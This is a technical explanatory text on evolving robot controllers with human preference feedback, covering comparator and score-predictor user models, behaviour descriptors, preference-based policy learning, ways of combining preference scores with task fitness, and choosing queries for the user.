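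The simulated user ranked drawings by a single number, so its preferences could not be circular, and a model that gives scores could have reproduced its rankings perfectly. The comparator must have done better because it was easier to train or because its mistakes did less harm to the search.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra pairs from the effect of the invented distances. Training a score predictor directly on pairs could do so. With the Bradley-Terry model, for example, the program adjusts the predicted values of A and B until the difference between them fits the user's answer. This method uses every pair, needs no target numbers, and still gives one score per behaviour. The model of Choi and colleagues is trained in much this way, as is the linear ranking model in Preference-based Policy Learning, a robot-learning method. Hornby and Bongard didn't try this method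 on their drawings, so their result is good evidence against learning scores from layers but only weak evidence against score predictors in general.

### What a comparator costs

A comparator's predictions can be circular even if the user's preferences are not. It compares each pair separately, and nothing in an ordinary network prevents it from predicting that the user prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a search that relies on tournaments, A could replace B, C could replace A, and B could replace C. Each replacement would count as an improvement, but the population would be back where it started.

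The network may also favour whichever design comes first, because it has separate connections for the first and second designs. To counter this, the program can train the network on each pair in both orders, or run it in both orders and average the results, though running it both ways doubles the number of predictions.

Tournaments of size two let the search run without a ranking, but the program still needs one to pick the best 15 of 75 designs for the next screen. Comparing every pair takes 2,775 predictions, against 75 with a score predictor, though small networks can make them quickly compared with running a physics simulation. Turning the results into a ranking is harder. If the program counts wins, three designs that beat each other in a circle each have one win and one loss among themselves, so the count doesn't show which is best. A design's total also depends on the rest of the population,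 so it can change between generations even if the design doesn't. In the robot work, Hornby and Bongard needed a number for each controller to use alongside its task fitness, so they averaged a comparator's outputs into a preference score.

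## How a behaviour is described to the model

Comparators and score predictors are both user models that take a behaviour descriptor as input, which is a list of numbers representing the behaviour. Nine lengths and angles were enough to describe a drawing of four lines, but a robot's trial has no such obvious summary. In the wall task, 11 sensors read at each of 1,000 time steps produce 11,000 numbers per trial, while the user gives about 30 answers in a run. The designer has to choose which of those numbers to give the model, or what to calculate from them, and a bad choice can make even perfect answers from the user useless.

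### Similar behaviours, similar descriptors

The model must predict the user's opinion of thousands of controllers from the few dozen she has judged, so it has to rely on how similar their behaviours are. Behaviours she would judge alike need descriptors that are close together. If two robots stumble towards the edge of the wall in the same way but their descriptors are far apart, her liking for the first won't raise the model's rating of the second. It is worse if a robot that rounds the wall has the same descriptor as one that falls over, because no number of her judgements can then teach the model to tell them apart.

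The full sensor record can make similar behaviours look different. If two robots take the same route with the same gait but half a step out of time, their touch readings will disagree for much of the trial. A model with 11,000 inputs can also fit 30 of the user's answers in countless ways, most of which will predict the next answer badly.

A model could instead use the controller's own weights, which would let it rate a controller without simulating it, because the weights are known before the trial starts. The wall robot has only 44 of them. But the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the robots behave. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) illustrates this with a toy problem called RiverSwim. A robot starts at the left end of a row of positions and has to reach the right end. Its controller lists one instruction for each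 position, either "left" or "right". The robot moves right until it comes to a position marked "left", and never gets past it.

With ten positions there are 1,024 possible controllers but only ten behaviours, one for each position the robot can reach. Changing only the first instruction turns a controller that crosses the whole row into one that never leaves the start. Two controllers that both begin with "left" behave identically even if their other nine instructions all differ.

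Neural networks have the same problem. The maze robot in the same paper has a network with ten hidden neurons between its sensors and its motors. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the behaviour. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a typical behaviour corresponds to at least that many lists of weights.

A controller's weights also leave out the robot's surroundings. *CRED* (2026), a paper on learning what people want from robots, points out that the same path can cross different terrain in a different environment, so its features depend on both the path and the environment. When a user puts planks above the hanging rungs, the controllers' weights stay the same, but some of the robots now bump into the planks.

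### Describing a trial by where the time goes

Akrour and colleagues developed Preference-based Policy Learning (a "policy" is their word for a controller) for swarms of small, cheap robots. Simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation, and the robots differ because of loose manufacturing tolerances, so they wanted a method that could run on the robots themselves. This ruled out descriptors such as the distance to the target, which is available in a simulator but which a simple robot can't measure. They could use only the robot's log of its sensor readings and motor commands.

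The program turns this log into a descriptor in two steps. First, it builds a list of typical situations, which the paper calls sensori-motor states. At each time step, it compares the current sensor and motor values with every state on the list. If each stored state differs from the current values by more than a threshold, ε, in at least one sensor or motor, the program adds the current values as a new state. Second, it calculates the descriptor, which gives, for each state, the share of the trial during which the robot's values were within ε of that state.

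Suppose ε is 0.45 and a robot has one motor and one sensor, which reads higher near a wall. At the first time step the sensor reads 0.0 and the motor runs at 1.0, so the robot is driving through open space. The program stores these values as state 1. Later values of 0.2 and 0.9 are close enough to state 1 that the program doesn't store a new state. When the robot slows down beside a wall, the values are 0.8 and 0.1, and the program stores them as state 2. If the robot spends 700 of 1,000 steps near state 1 and 300 near state 2, its descriptor is (0.7, 0.3).

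The list grows as new controllers get into new situations. If a later robot discovers a third state, the first robot's descriptor becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0), so old and new behaviours stay comparable. The maze robot had eight infrared sensors and two motors, ε was 0.45, and the list stayed below 1,000 states.

Controllers that behave alike get the same descriptor. In one test problem, a controller assigns one of four directions to each square of a 4 × 4 grid. That allows 4¹⁶ controllers, about 4.3 billion, but they produce only 6,334 different descriptors.

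The descriptor doesn't record order, so a robot that drives for 700 steps and then stops beside a wall looks the same as one that starts beside the wall and then drives away. The robot's starting position also affects the shares, although Akrour and colleagues suggest that discarding the first part of each trial would reduce this. They see the method's main limitation as the growth in the number of states, which rises exponentially as the designer makes ε smaller to capture finer distinctions.

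### Scoring each state

The user model is a score predictor, and it is about as simple as one can be. It gives each state i a weight wᵢ, multiplies the weight by the share of time μᵢ that the robot spent in that state, and adds up the results:

J(μ) = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₙμₙ

The program fits the weights directly to the user's ranking, without target numbers. After she has ranked t behaviours there are t(t − 1)/2 ordered pairs. For each pair in which she prefers behaviour i to behaviour j, the program imposes a constraint:

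J(μᵢ) − J(μⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ, with ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The preferred behaviour should score at least one point more than the other. The slack variable ξᵢⱼ measures how far a pair falls short of this, and allowing shortfalls means that one answer that doesn't fit the others won't make the problem unsolvable. The program finds the weights that minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ. The first part keeps the weights small, and the second penalises the shortfalls. The constant C, which was 1 in the experiments, sets the balance between them.

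If the user prefers the robot with the descriptor (0.7, 0.3) to another that spends most of its time beside the wall, with (0.2, 0.8), the smallest weights that fully satisfy the constraint are 1 for open space and −1 for standing by the wall. These give the robots scores of 0.4 and −0.6. The model can now rate a robot the user has never seen. One with the descriptor (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.8, higher than either of the first two.

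The weights can go down as well as up. Early in training, driving in the open may distinguish the better robots from those that don't move, but once all of them drive, its weight may fall to zero. But a weighted sum can't express everything a user might want. For example, a user may not mind a robot touching a wall as long as it then turns away, and the model can't reward that combination.

### Searching for better and unfamiliar controllers

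Between demonstrations, the program searches for a controller worth showing to the user. It uses a (1+λ) evolution strategy, in which one parent produces λ mutants (here, 7) and the best of them replaces the parent if it scores higher. The mutations grow by a factor of 1.5 after an improvement and shrink by about 10% after a failure, so four failures cancel one success. Every mutant has to run a trial to get a descriptor. In the maze, the search went through ten rounds of seven mutants before each demonstration, so the user saw about one controller in 70.

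If the search used only J, it would have no reason to try anything new. A state that no demonstrated robot has visited has a weight of 0, so time spent there earns nothing. Akrour and colleagues therefore select controllers by a sum:

F(μ) = J(μ) + αE(μ)

E is a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour. To calculate it, the program compares the new controller with each one it has already demonstrated. It counts the states that only the new controller visited (a), those that only the old one visited (b), and those that both visited (c), and works out

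Δ = (a + b − c) / (√(a + c) × √(b + c))

If both controllers visited exactly the same states, Δ is −1. If each visited ten states, Δ is 0.5 when they share five and 2 when they share none. E is the smallest of these values, so a controller gets a large bonus only if it differs from everything the user has seen.

The factor α sets the weight of the bonus. It rises when the latest demonstration is an improvement and falls by a smaller step when it isn't, so the search explores more widely while the demonstrations are improving. Akrour and colleagues found that the bonus made an important difference in the grid problem.

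They also chose the first two demonstrations carefully because random controllers tend to be dull and hard to rank. The first was the random controller that spread its time most evenly over many states, and the second was the one most different from the first. After the first few demonstrations, though, runs that started from ordinary random controllers did just as well in the maze, and they may even have ended up better in a later task with two robots.

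### What the proof covers

The paper proves that the method makes progress on RiverSwim. If the best controller so far reaches a certain position in a row of N, a mutation produces a controller that gets exactly one position further with a probability of at least 1/(eN), where e is about 2.72. For ten positions, that is at least about 3.7% per mutation. The paper also proves that, if α is small enough, the method will use the sum F to select such a controller for demonstration once it appears.

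The proof's assumptions are very favourable. The user never makes a mistake and always prefers the robot that got further right. The descriptor is a row of 1s for the positions visited, followed by 0s, so it contains exactly what she judges by. Every step to the right is an improvement, so the problem has no local optimum like the one at the wall. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks or mazes, for which the evidence is experimental.

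### Results with a simulated expert

Akrour and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 41 runs. They designed the method to work without a simulator, but tested it in one so that others could reproduce the results. The "expert" was a simulated user that ranked behaviours by a fixed rule.

In the maze, the robot had 2,000 time steps to reach a target zone, and following a known route would take about 1,000. The simulated user preferred whichever robot got closer to the zone or reached it sooner, and called a tie if the difference was less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps. The infrared sensors had a range of 6 cm in an arena of 6.4 square metres, so their readings were the same everywhere away from the walls. On average, Preference-based Policy Learning reached the zone after 39 demonstrations. The same evolution strategy took 140 when it used the expert's preferences directly,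 without a user model.

To test the descriptor itself, Akrour and colleagues then gave the user model the controller's 121 weights in place of the time shares and kept the rest of the method the same. The model no longer did better than using the expert's preferences directly. Descriptors based on weights put unlike behaviours close together and like ones far apart, and a few dozen answers couldn't make up for that. The number of inputs wasn't the problem, since there were probably fewer weights than states, which could number nearly 1,000.

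The model saves the user's time, but not the robot's. With 70 trials before each demonstration, 39 demonstrations take about 2,700 trials. These are easy to run in a simulator, but a real robot would have to perform every one.

In the third experiment, two robots with the same controller had to explore an arena together. The simulated user counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while the two were close to each other. Staying close while exploring is hard to achieve by luck, because most controllers make the robots wander apart, and the robots' sensors can barely tell another robot from an obstacle. The model reduced the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten.

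The small grid was the exception: novelty search found a perfect controller there by about the 20th demonstration, while Preference-based Policy Learning needed about 30. Trying whatever is different works well on a grid that small. But novelty search then moved on to other behaviours and found an average of only two perfect controllers in the first 100 steps, compared with about 25 for the preference method.

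The choice of descriptor also matters to novelty search, which did worse in the maze than even using the expert's preferences directly. Novelty search had succeeded in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, but they allowed far more trials and measured novelty by where the robot ended up. Akrour and colleagues measured it by sensor states, and a robot that senses the same thing in most of the maze can go somewhere new without its behaviour counting as different.

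### One moment from the middle of the trial

The wall experiments used a much shorter descriptor of six numbers, the readings of the five light sensors and the compass at step 500, halfway through the trial. The comparator therefore has 12 inputs, six for each robot, followed by one layer of 12 hidden neurons and a single output. Hornby and Bongard compressed the description this far to make learning easier. They say designing such descriptors is a difficult problem in general, and they don't try to solve it.

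Each light reading depends on the sensor's distance from the light source, and no robot went far enough for a reading to drop to zero. Five distances measured at different points on the body, together with a heading, nearly determine the robot's position. The descriptor therefore contains little more than the robot's approximate position at step 500.

The six numbers that describe a behaviour can't distinguish robots that behave differently only after step 500. Two robots that stand in the same place and face the same way at that step get the same numbers, even if one later rounds the wall and the other topples over. The description also leaves out the touch sensors and how the robot got there, so it holds hardly any information about gait. Yet Hornby and Bongard asked people for their preferences because they believed people have good intuitions about legged movement. The model couldn't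 learn the preferences of a user who favoured a promising stumble over a steady shuffle.

Answers like that could also make training fail. The program trains the network on each pair in both orders, with opposite targets. Training stops when the network gets every comparison in the preference table right, or when it reaches a limit on the number of passes through the table. If the user prefers one of two robots with identical descriptors, the network receives the same 12 inputs for both orders and can't get both right. Training then runs to the limit, which is 400,000 passes for ten judged controllers, and counts as a failure.

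None of this arose in the experiments, because the simulated user judged the robots by how far right they stood at step 500, when the snapshot was taken. The descriptor therefore contained almost exactly the information the user judged by, which made the model's task unusually easy. The later experiments with two users used the same simulated user and snapshot. The maze was a harder test because the simulated user judged by distance to the target, which was not in the descriptor. The model had to learn which sensor states were associated with getting closer to the target.

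Increasing the number of snapshots to ten per trial would capture many of the later differences, but the comparator would then have 120 inputs and still only about 30 answers to learn from. Time shares cover the whole trial but lose the order of events. Akrour and colleagues point out that the user may like or dislike only one fragment of a behaviour, which is a problem for both approaches.

### Asking which behaviours look alike

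A designer who chooses the descriptor by hand has to guess what users will care about. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead learn the descriptor from people's judgements of similarity. A judge looks at three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. Because the judge isn't asked which solution is better, the answers can supply a descriptor but can't show what the user wants.

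The program starts with a long list of features for each solution and reduces it to two numbers, each a weighted sum of the features. It adjusts the weights to reduce the following error:

max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

Here D is the distance between two solutions' descriptors, m is a margin, and the judge has said that solution 2 is more like solution 1 than solution 3 is. If m is 1, and solution 1 is 2 units from solution 2 and 2.5 units from solution 3, the error is 0.5. The error falls to zero once solution 3 is at least one unit further from solution 1 than solution 2 is.

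Ding and colleagues used the two numbers to guide MAP-Elites, a search method that divides the space of descriptors into a grid and keeps the best solution it finds for each cell. They tested this on a simulated arm with ten joints, where the aim was to reach as many points as possible, and on a robot in a maze, where the aim was to end up in as many places as possible. In both tasks, a program made the judgements by comparing true positions, 1,000 for the arm and 200 for the maze. Ding and colleagues used a quarter of these at the start and the rest in three later updates, as the search found better solutions.

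The scores below add up the quality of the best solution in each cell, on a scale from 0 to 100. To compute them, Ding and colleagues sorted every method's solutions by true position.

| Descriptor | Arm, everything found | Arm, kept at the end | Maze, everything found | Maze, kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Learned from judgements, with updates | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
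| Learned from judgements, once at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Best result without judgements | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

With the learned descriptor, the search found nearly as many good solutions as with the true position, but the descriptor was less reliable for choosing which ones to keep. In the maze, the final solutions scored only about half as much as those found with true positions, and no better than those from a descriptor learned without any judgements. The updates made a large difference on the arm, probably because the random solutions at the start are poor examples of what the search finds later.

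As in the wall task, the test suited the method, because a weighted sum of the features could reproduce exactly what the judge was comparing. The program had only to find the right weights. For the arm, the features were the sines and cosines of the angles at which the segments point, and adding these up gives the position of the arm's tip. For the maze, they were the robot's coordinates at every step, including the last. If the features had omitted the final position, the program could not have recovered it from any number of judgements.

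Ding and colleagues also reversed some of the judgements about the arm at random. The score for all solutions found barely changed with 5% reversed, at 72.4, but fell to 62.6 with 20%. The score for the solutions kept at the end fell further, from 56.4 to 35.4. Only a third task, generating images, used data from real people, in the form of a model trained on their judgements of which pictures look alike.

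*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a similar approach, also using MAP-Elites. It reports that the learned descriptors matched human requirements much better than descriptors learned from the data alone.

### Learning from what people choose to try

Answering hundreds of similarity questions would tire the user before she had compared any robots. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) avoid these questions by using information that people give anyway. They had 25 people design signals for Kuri, a small home robot, to show, for instance, that it was searching for an object or had found it. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement. Participants could browse up to 100 options at a time and use the robot to try out those that interested them.

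The program puts the options a person tried in one group and those they ignored in another, then trains a network to give options in the same group similar descriptors. Its error formula is much like Ding and colleagues'. On average, each participant tried about 73 options, at 9 seconds each. Participants could also choose their favourite of three options, but they did this only about 15 times each, and each choice took 27 seconds.

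To test the descriptors, the researchers asked 42 other people to rank signals in sets of five. They trained a model of each person's preferences on 70% of that person's data and tested it on the rest. For videos and sounds, the most accurate predictions came from descriptors that combined this training with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. For head movements, the new descriptors were only as accurate as those from an untrained network with random weights.

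The researchers also tried a simple weighted-sum model with descriptors of five different lengths. A version of their method came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but they had entered three versions against four alternatives, and the version trained only on people's choices came first just once. The choices seem to help most when combined with other training, and the best combination depends on the kind of behaviour.

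According to the paper, head gestures of fear and excitement involve very similar joint positions but mean quite different things to a person watching. An autoencoder therefore gives them similar descriptors, even though a user may love one and hate the other.

All the signals in this study came from a fixed collection and worked as intended, so participants chose between styles. But early in an evolutionary search, most robots fail at the task, and later ones may do things that no robot in the training data did. Nobody in these studies tested whether a descriptor learned from one group of people would still work on behaviours that evolve later. In later work on robot handovers, Dennler and colleagues take a learned descriptor as given and fit a weighted sum to it.

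Even if a descriptor contains everything the user cares about, the model can learn the wrong preferences when she doesn't attend to every feature in every query. She may watch the legs in one pair of robots and the distance covered in the next. To account for this, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature a number in each query for how strongly it influences her answer. The robot has to set these numbers before it asks, so they are assumptions about what she will notice. If she looks at something else, the model will attribute her choice to the wrong feature.

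## How the model's predictions enter the fitness function

Evolution selects controllers by fitness, so the designer must decide how the user model's predictions affect it. The predictions can replace task fitness, multiply it, or serve as a separate objective. On the wall task, this choice affects whether a robot heading for the edge survives selection and what happens to a good robot that the model wrongly scores low.

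### Replacing task fitness

In the drawing system of Hornby and Bongard (2012), the user model alone guides the search between screens. Another paper, *Learning Comparative User Models for Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search* (Hornby and Bongard, 2012), reports that the approach made the search 2.5 times faster than basic interactive evolution when a simulated user did the judging. Preference-based Policy Learning also uses no task fitness, but it adds a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour.

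This design suits tasks that have no usable fitness formula. It would probably fail on the wall task, even with a perfect model, because the simulated user prefers the robot further to the right at the halfway point, regardless of where the target is. If fitness consisted only of the model's predictions, the search would favour robots that run to the right as fast as they can and keep going past the edge of the wall. Only task fitness rewards a robot for turning back towards the target.

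The predictions would also give the search very little guidance at the start. Hornby and Bongard say that their user models learn more slowly than evolution improves the robots, and that the predictions stay near 0.5, which means "no idea", until the user has given many answers. If every controller gets the same prediction, selection is random. The drawing system had less trouble with this because one screen of 15 drawings could give it 36 ordered pairs.

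### The task fitness formula

The wall experiments therefore keep task fitness, which Hornby and Bongard write as f_u, with u for "unscaled":

f_u = 1 / (1 + D)

D = (1 / 5T) × Σᵢ Σₜ |sᵢ(t) − sᵢ*|

Here sᵢ(t) is the reading of light sensor i at time step t, and sᵢ* is the reading that sensor would give at the target. The sums cover the five light sensors and all T = 1,000 steps, so D is the average gap between the robot's readings and the readings at the target. A robot with no gap would score 1. The score of 0.88 that a robot can reach without rounding the wall corresponds to an average gap of about 0.14, and a score of 0.80 to a gap of 0.25.

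Each reading lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 and f_u can't fall below 0.5. In practice the scores are closer together than that, because a reading falls steadily with distance and reaches zero 40 units from the light, about five times further than any robot travelled. In the two runs that Hornby and Bongard plot, the best controller's task fitness stays between 0.70 and 0.95.

Because D averages over the whole trial, the steps a robot spends on a detour count as much as the steps it spends at the target. In an invented example, a robot's gap averages 0.25 for 600 steps while it rounds the wall, then 0.02 for 400 steps beside the target. Its D is 0.158 and its task fitness is 0.86, slightly less than a robot can get by standing at the wall. So the formula can undervalue a complete solution as well as the first steps towards one. Hornby and Bongard sensibly count a run as a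 success if a robot gets past the wall, whatever its fitness.

### Turning predicted wins into a preference score

The comparator evaluates two behaviours at a time, but the fitness function needs one number per controller. To get this number, the program runs the comparator on every pairing in the current population. For each pairing, the comparator gives a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the user would prefer the first controller, 0 means that she would prefer the second, and 0.5 means that the model can't predict which she would prefer. A controller's preference score, σ, is its average result against all 30 members of the population.

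That takes 30 × 30 = 900 predictions per generation, including 30 that compare a controller with itself, which should each come out at about 0.5. A controller's σ is therefore about 0.98 (29.5/30) if the comparator predicts with certainty that the user would prefer it to each of the other 29, and about 0.02 if it predicts with certainty that the user would prefer each of the others.

Before the user has answered anything, the program sets σ to 0.5 for every controller. The scores spread out as the comparator learns, but their average should stay near 0.5, because a predicted win for one controller is a predicted loss for another. The preference score therefore measures how a controller compares with the rest of its generation. If every robot in the generation falls over, a σ of 0.9 means only that the user would probably like that controller better than the others.

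### Multiplying task fitness by the preference score

Bernatskiy, Hornby and Bongard (2014), in *Improving Robot Behavior Optimization by Combining User Preferences*, combined the two numbers by multiplying them:

f = f_u × σ

The table shows how this can free a search from the wall. All the values of σ are invented, as is the 0.80.

| Robot | Task fitness | σ at the start | Product | σ after some answers | Product |
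|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at the wall | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Heading for the edge | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

At the start, the preference score halves both fitness values, so the stuck robot still has the higher fitness. Once the comparator has learned that the user likes robots that head for the edge, the order reverses.

The robot heading for the edge can win even if the model predicts only a slight preference for it. The stuck robot has 1.1 times the task fitness, so the other robot wins if its σ is more than 1.1 times as high. If the stuck robot has a σ of 0.50, the other needs a σ above 0.55, a difference of just over 1.5 predicted wins out of 30.

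### Fitness that depends on the rest of the population

Since σ depends on the other controllers, the same two robots can swap ranks even if the robots and the comparator stay the same. Suppose, again with invented values, that the comparator gives either robot 0.95 against one that has fallen over, gives the robot heading for the edge 0.90 against a stuck one, and gives 0.50 when two robots behave alike. Which of the two ranks higher then depends on what the other 28 controllers do.

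| The other 28 controllers | σ, stuck robot | σ, edge robot | Product, stuck robot | Product, edge robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall over | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Stand at the wall | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Head for the edge | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

In a population of robots that fall over, both robots win nearly all their comparisons, so σ hardly separates them and selection depends on task fitness, but in a population stuck at the wall, σ separates them sharply. The user's preference therefore has the most influence when it is most useful to the search. But if a robot heads for the edge while most of the others are still falling over, the search may discard it and have to find the same behaviour again later.

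The edge robot's fitness also drops from 0.71 to 0.41 as others like it fill the population. A falling best score therefore doesn't mean the robots are getting worse, and fitness values from different generations aren't comparable. To follow a run's progress, Hornby and Bongard plot the task fitness and the preference score of the current best controller separately.

### How a product can reject a good controller

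Because the search selects by the product of task fitness and σ, only the ratios between candidates' values affect selection. The highest possible task fitness is twice the lowest, while the highest σ can be 59 times the lowest (29.5 against 0.5). The model's predictions can therefore outweigh task fitness almost completely, since task fitness can outweigh a difference in σ only when that difference is less than twofold.

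A robot that rounds the wall on the left might have a task fitness of 0.95. If the model was trained on a user who prefers robots further to the right, it might give this robot a σ of 0.05. The product is about 0.05, far below the 0.31 of the stuck robot in the earlier example, so the search would discard the robot that solved the task and keep the stuck one. Robots did succeed by going left in some of the runs where Hornby and Bongard added a second simulated user, who preferred the left.

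A high σ can just as easily lift a robot with poor task fitness above one with good task fitness. A robot with a task fitness of 0.70 and a σ of 0.90 scores 0.63, while one with a task fitness of 0.95 and a σ of 0.50 scores 0.48. This lets the user's insight override a misleading task fitness formula when the comparator is right, but the formula can do little to correct the comparator when it is wrong.

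A designer could reduce the model's influence by limiting σ to a narrower range, such as 0.5 to 1, or increase the influence of task fitness by stretching its scale. Either change alters how much task fitness a robot can give up in exchange for being better liked. The right balance probably changes during a run. It should favour the user's preference while the robots are stuck and task fitness once they have found a way round.

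A robot that just clears the edge of the wall takes a shorter route to the target than one that swings wide, but under its rule, the simulated user prefers the wide one if it is further to the right at the halfway point. The simulated user stopped answering once it saw a robot get past the wall, but the search still had the model trained on its earlier answers, which would go on favouring wide turns.

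### Pareto selection and age

Pareto selection doesn't require weighting the objectives against each other because it never combines them into one number. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The controllers that no other controller dominates survive, and together they form the Pareto front.

The wall experiments use a method of this kind, Schmidt and Lipson's Age-Fitness Pareto Optimization, whose two objectives are high fitness and low age. A controller's age is the number of generations it has spent in the population, and in Schmidt and Lipson's method a mutated copy inherits its parent's age. A new controller therefore counts as old if its line has been evolving for 200 generations.

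Here is how selection would treat five controllers with invented values:

| Controller | Age | Fitness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 200 | 0.48 | Kept, because none is fitter |
| **Q** | 150 | 0.40 | Removed, because R is younger and fitter |
| **R** | 60 | 0.44 | Kept, because only P is fitter and P is older |
| **S** | 5 | 0.25 | Kept, because only T is younger and T is less fit |
| **T** | 0 | 0.20 | Kept, because none is younger |

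If these four survivors were the whole front in a population of 30, the next generation would consist of the four, one new random controller and 25 mutated copies of the survivors.

T's line has time to improve because only controllers at least as young can remove it. The search gets a fresh start in every generation and can still keep its best controller.

Age can't fix a misleading fitness function, however. If the function leads nearly every new lineage to the wall, the search keeps ending up there. Hornby and Bongard note that searches can get trapped on some tasks even with age or novelty as an extra objective, which is why they bring in the user.

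In the wall experiments, this scheme uses the product f_u × σ as fitness. A controller that the model scores poorly can still survive for a while if it is young. But even if it is the only controller that has got a robot round the wall, it is removed once another controller of the same age or younger has a higher product.

### Preference as a separate objective

Bongard and Hornby's 2013 paper added the user's preference to Age-Fitness Pareto Optimization as a separate objective. The search then compares controllers on task fitness, preference score and age. The next table applies both designs to four robots of the same age, again with invented values.

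| Robot | Task fitness | σ | Product | With the product | With separate objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds the wall on the left | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Removed | Kept |
| Stuck at the wall | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.31 | Removed | Kept |
| Heads for the right edge | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | Kept | Kept |
| Circles near the start | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | Removed | Removed |

With separate objectives, selection keeps the robot that went left, because no other robot has a higher task fitness. Selection also depends only on how the controllers rank on each objective, so it doesn't matter that task fitness covers a narrow range and σ a wide one.

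The drawback is that the stuck robot also survives, since each added objective gives a controller another way to avoid being dominated. If 30 controllers had random, unrelated values, on average about 4 would be on the front with two objectives and about 9 with three. In a population of 30 with one place for a newcomer, that would leave about 25 places for mutated copies with two objectives and about 20 with three. Each survivor would therefore get about six copies with two objectives but only about two with three.

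The front is likely to be even larger when objectives conflict, as they do at the wall, where the robots that score highly on the formula are often the ones the user likes least. Some of the surviving robots will be useless. For example, a robot that runs to the right for the whole trial stays on the front as long as no other robot has a higher preference score, even if it never turns towards the target.

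Hornby and Bongard suspect that a growing front slowed their search in the runs where two users disagreed. They suggest a larger population or a different way of handling the front. A larger population gives each survivor more copies, but every copy needs a simulated trial, so the search completes fewer generations in the same time.

### What the wall experiments found

The 2013 paper tested the combination on the wall task with simulated users. The main result, as Hornby and Bongard summarise it, was that the search converged in less elapsed (wall-clock) time with the model and task fitness together than with either alone.

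That measure is fair because evolution pauses while the program trains the user model. In the later runs, these pauses appear as short stretches in which the best controller's age stops rising. A search without a model could use that time to run more generations, so comparing the methods by number of generations would unfairly favor the combined method.

The result makes sense because the simulated user's rule leads the robots to the edge, while task fitness alone leads them into the wall but supplies the target that the rule lacks. However, the experimenters knew where the wall was when they wrote the rule, so it was bound to guide the robots the right way. Woolley and Stanley cite the paper as evidence that people and objective-driven search can work well together on practical control problems, although programs did the judging in these experiments.

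The later experiments used the product. With one simulated user, 53 of the 300 runs (17.7%) succeeded, even though the user never made a mistake and the descriptor contained almost exactly what the user judged by. A run counted as a success if at least one controller in the population got past the wall during the last 20 generations.

It is hard to tell how much of the 17.7% was due to the preference score, because the experiments compared one user with two and didn't include runs on task fitness alone. They also didn't compare the product with separate objectives, so they can't show which works better. Hornby and Bongard give no reason for changing from one to the other, but they may have chosen multiplication to keep the Pareto front small in a population of only 30.

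### Letting the person switch, or judge every race

A search can also use task fitness and human judgement at different times. In Woolley and Stanley's maze system, the user chooses the computer's next step. The system has no user model and no formula for combining fitness with the user's judgement. When closeness to the goal is misleading, the user doesn't choose a step that relies on it.

If she chooses novelty search instead, it runs in the background and scores each robot by the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours seen so far. It normally stops when it has found enough new behaviours to fill the next population, then shows her the most novel ones first. She then judges which of them are promising, so the search can score robots on novelty alone.

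This avoids a fixed exchange rate, since the user can change her approach as the search goes on. Woolley and Stanley expect people to change what they select for as they make discoveries. But she has to make these decisions herself, whereas a user model keeps scoring controllers between her answers.

The last option is to use comparisons directly for selection, with neither a user model nor task fitness. SortCMA has the user sort the candidates. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that also handles controllers whose performance varies by chance from trial to trial. It compares sample trials of different controllers in pairs and runs a "race", a procedure that picks out the best controllers with high probability. An evolutionary search that needs only a ranking then uses the results.

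The method has theoretical guarantees for finding an approximation of the Smith set, the smallest group of controllers in which every member beats every controller outside the group. If one controller beats all the others, it is the only member. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat everything else, the group contains all three. The Smith set is therefore a sensible target even when preferences are circular.

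The drawback is the number of comparisons needed. If one controller's trials win 60% of the time against another's, identifying the better controller with 95% confidence takes about 185 comparisons by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. That is reasonable if a program does the judging, but a person who answers once a minute would need about three hours to compare that one pair.

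## Choosing which behaviours to show the user

The user can judge only a tiny fraction of the robots a search produces. How much her answers help depends on the query, which is the pair or set of behaviours the program asks her to judge.

A good query should improve the user model, show the user good behaviours, and be easy to judge. These aims often conflict. The user can easily choose between a robot heading for the edge of the wall and one that fell over at the start, but after a few answers the model can already predict her choice. The two fittest robots in a population are both good, but one may be a mutated copy of the other, and she can't tell them apart. Showing her two robots that fail in very different ways might greatly improve the model's predictions of which failures she minds least, but leave her unsure whether the search is making progress.

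### The fittest controller she hasn't seen

The wall system mostly shows the user good behaviours. Hornby and Bongard begin by ranking the controllers on the first Pareto front by fitness and showing the user the top two. Each time a controller has been placed in her ranking, the program picks the fittest one in the current population that no user has seen. She then compares it with earlier controllers chosen by binary search.

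Early in a run, when every controller still has a preference score near 0.5, the rule picks the controller with the highest task fitness, whose robot is probably standing at the wall. The user may not see a robot that veers towards the edge until much later, although her opinion of it would help the search most. She can still steer the search to the right by choosing between robots stuck at different points along the wall.

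The rule also treats a controller as new even if it moves exactly like one the user has already judged. If she were forced to choose between the two, she would have to guess.

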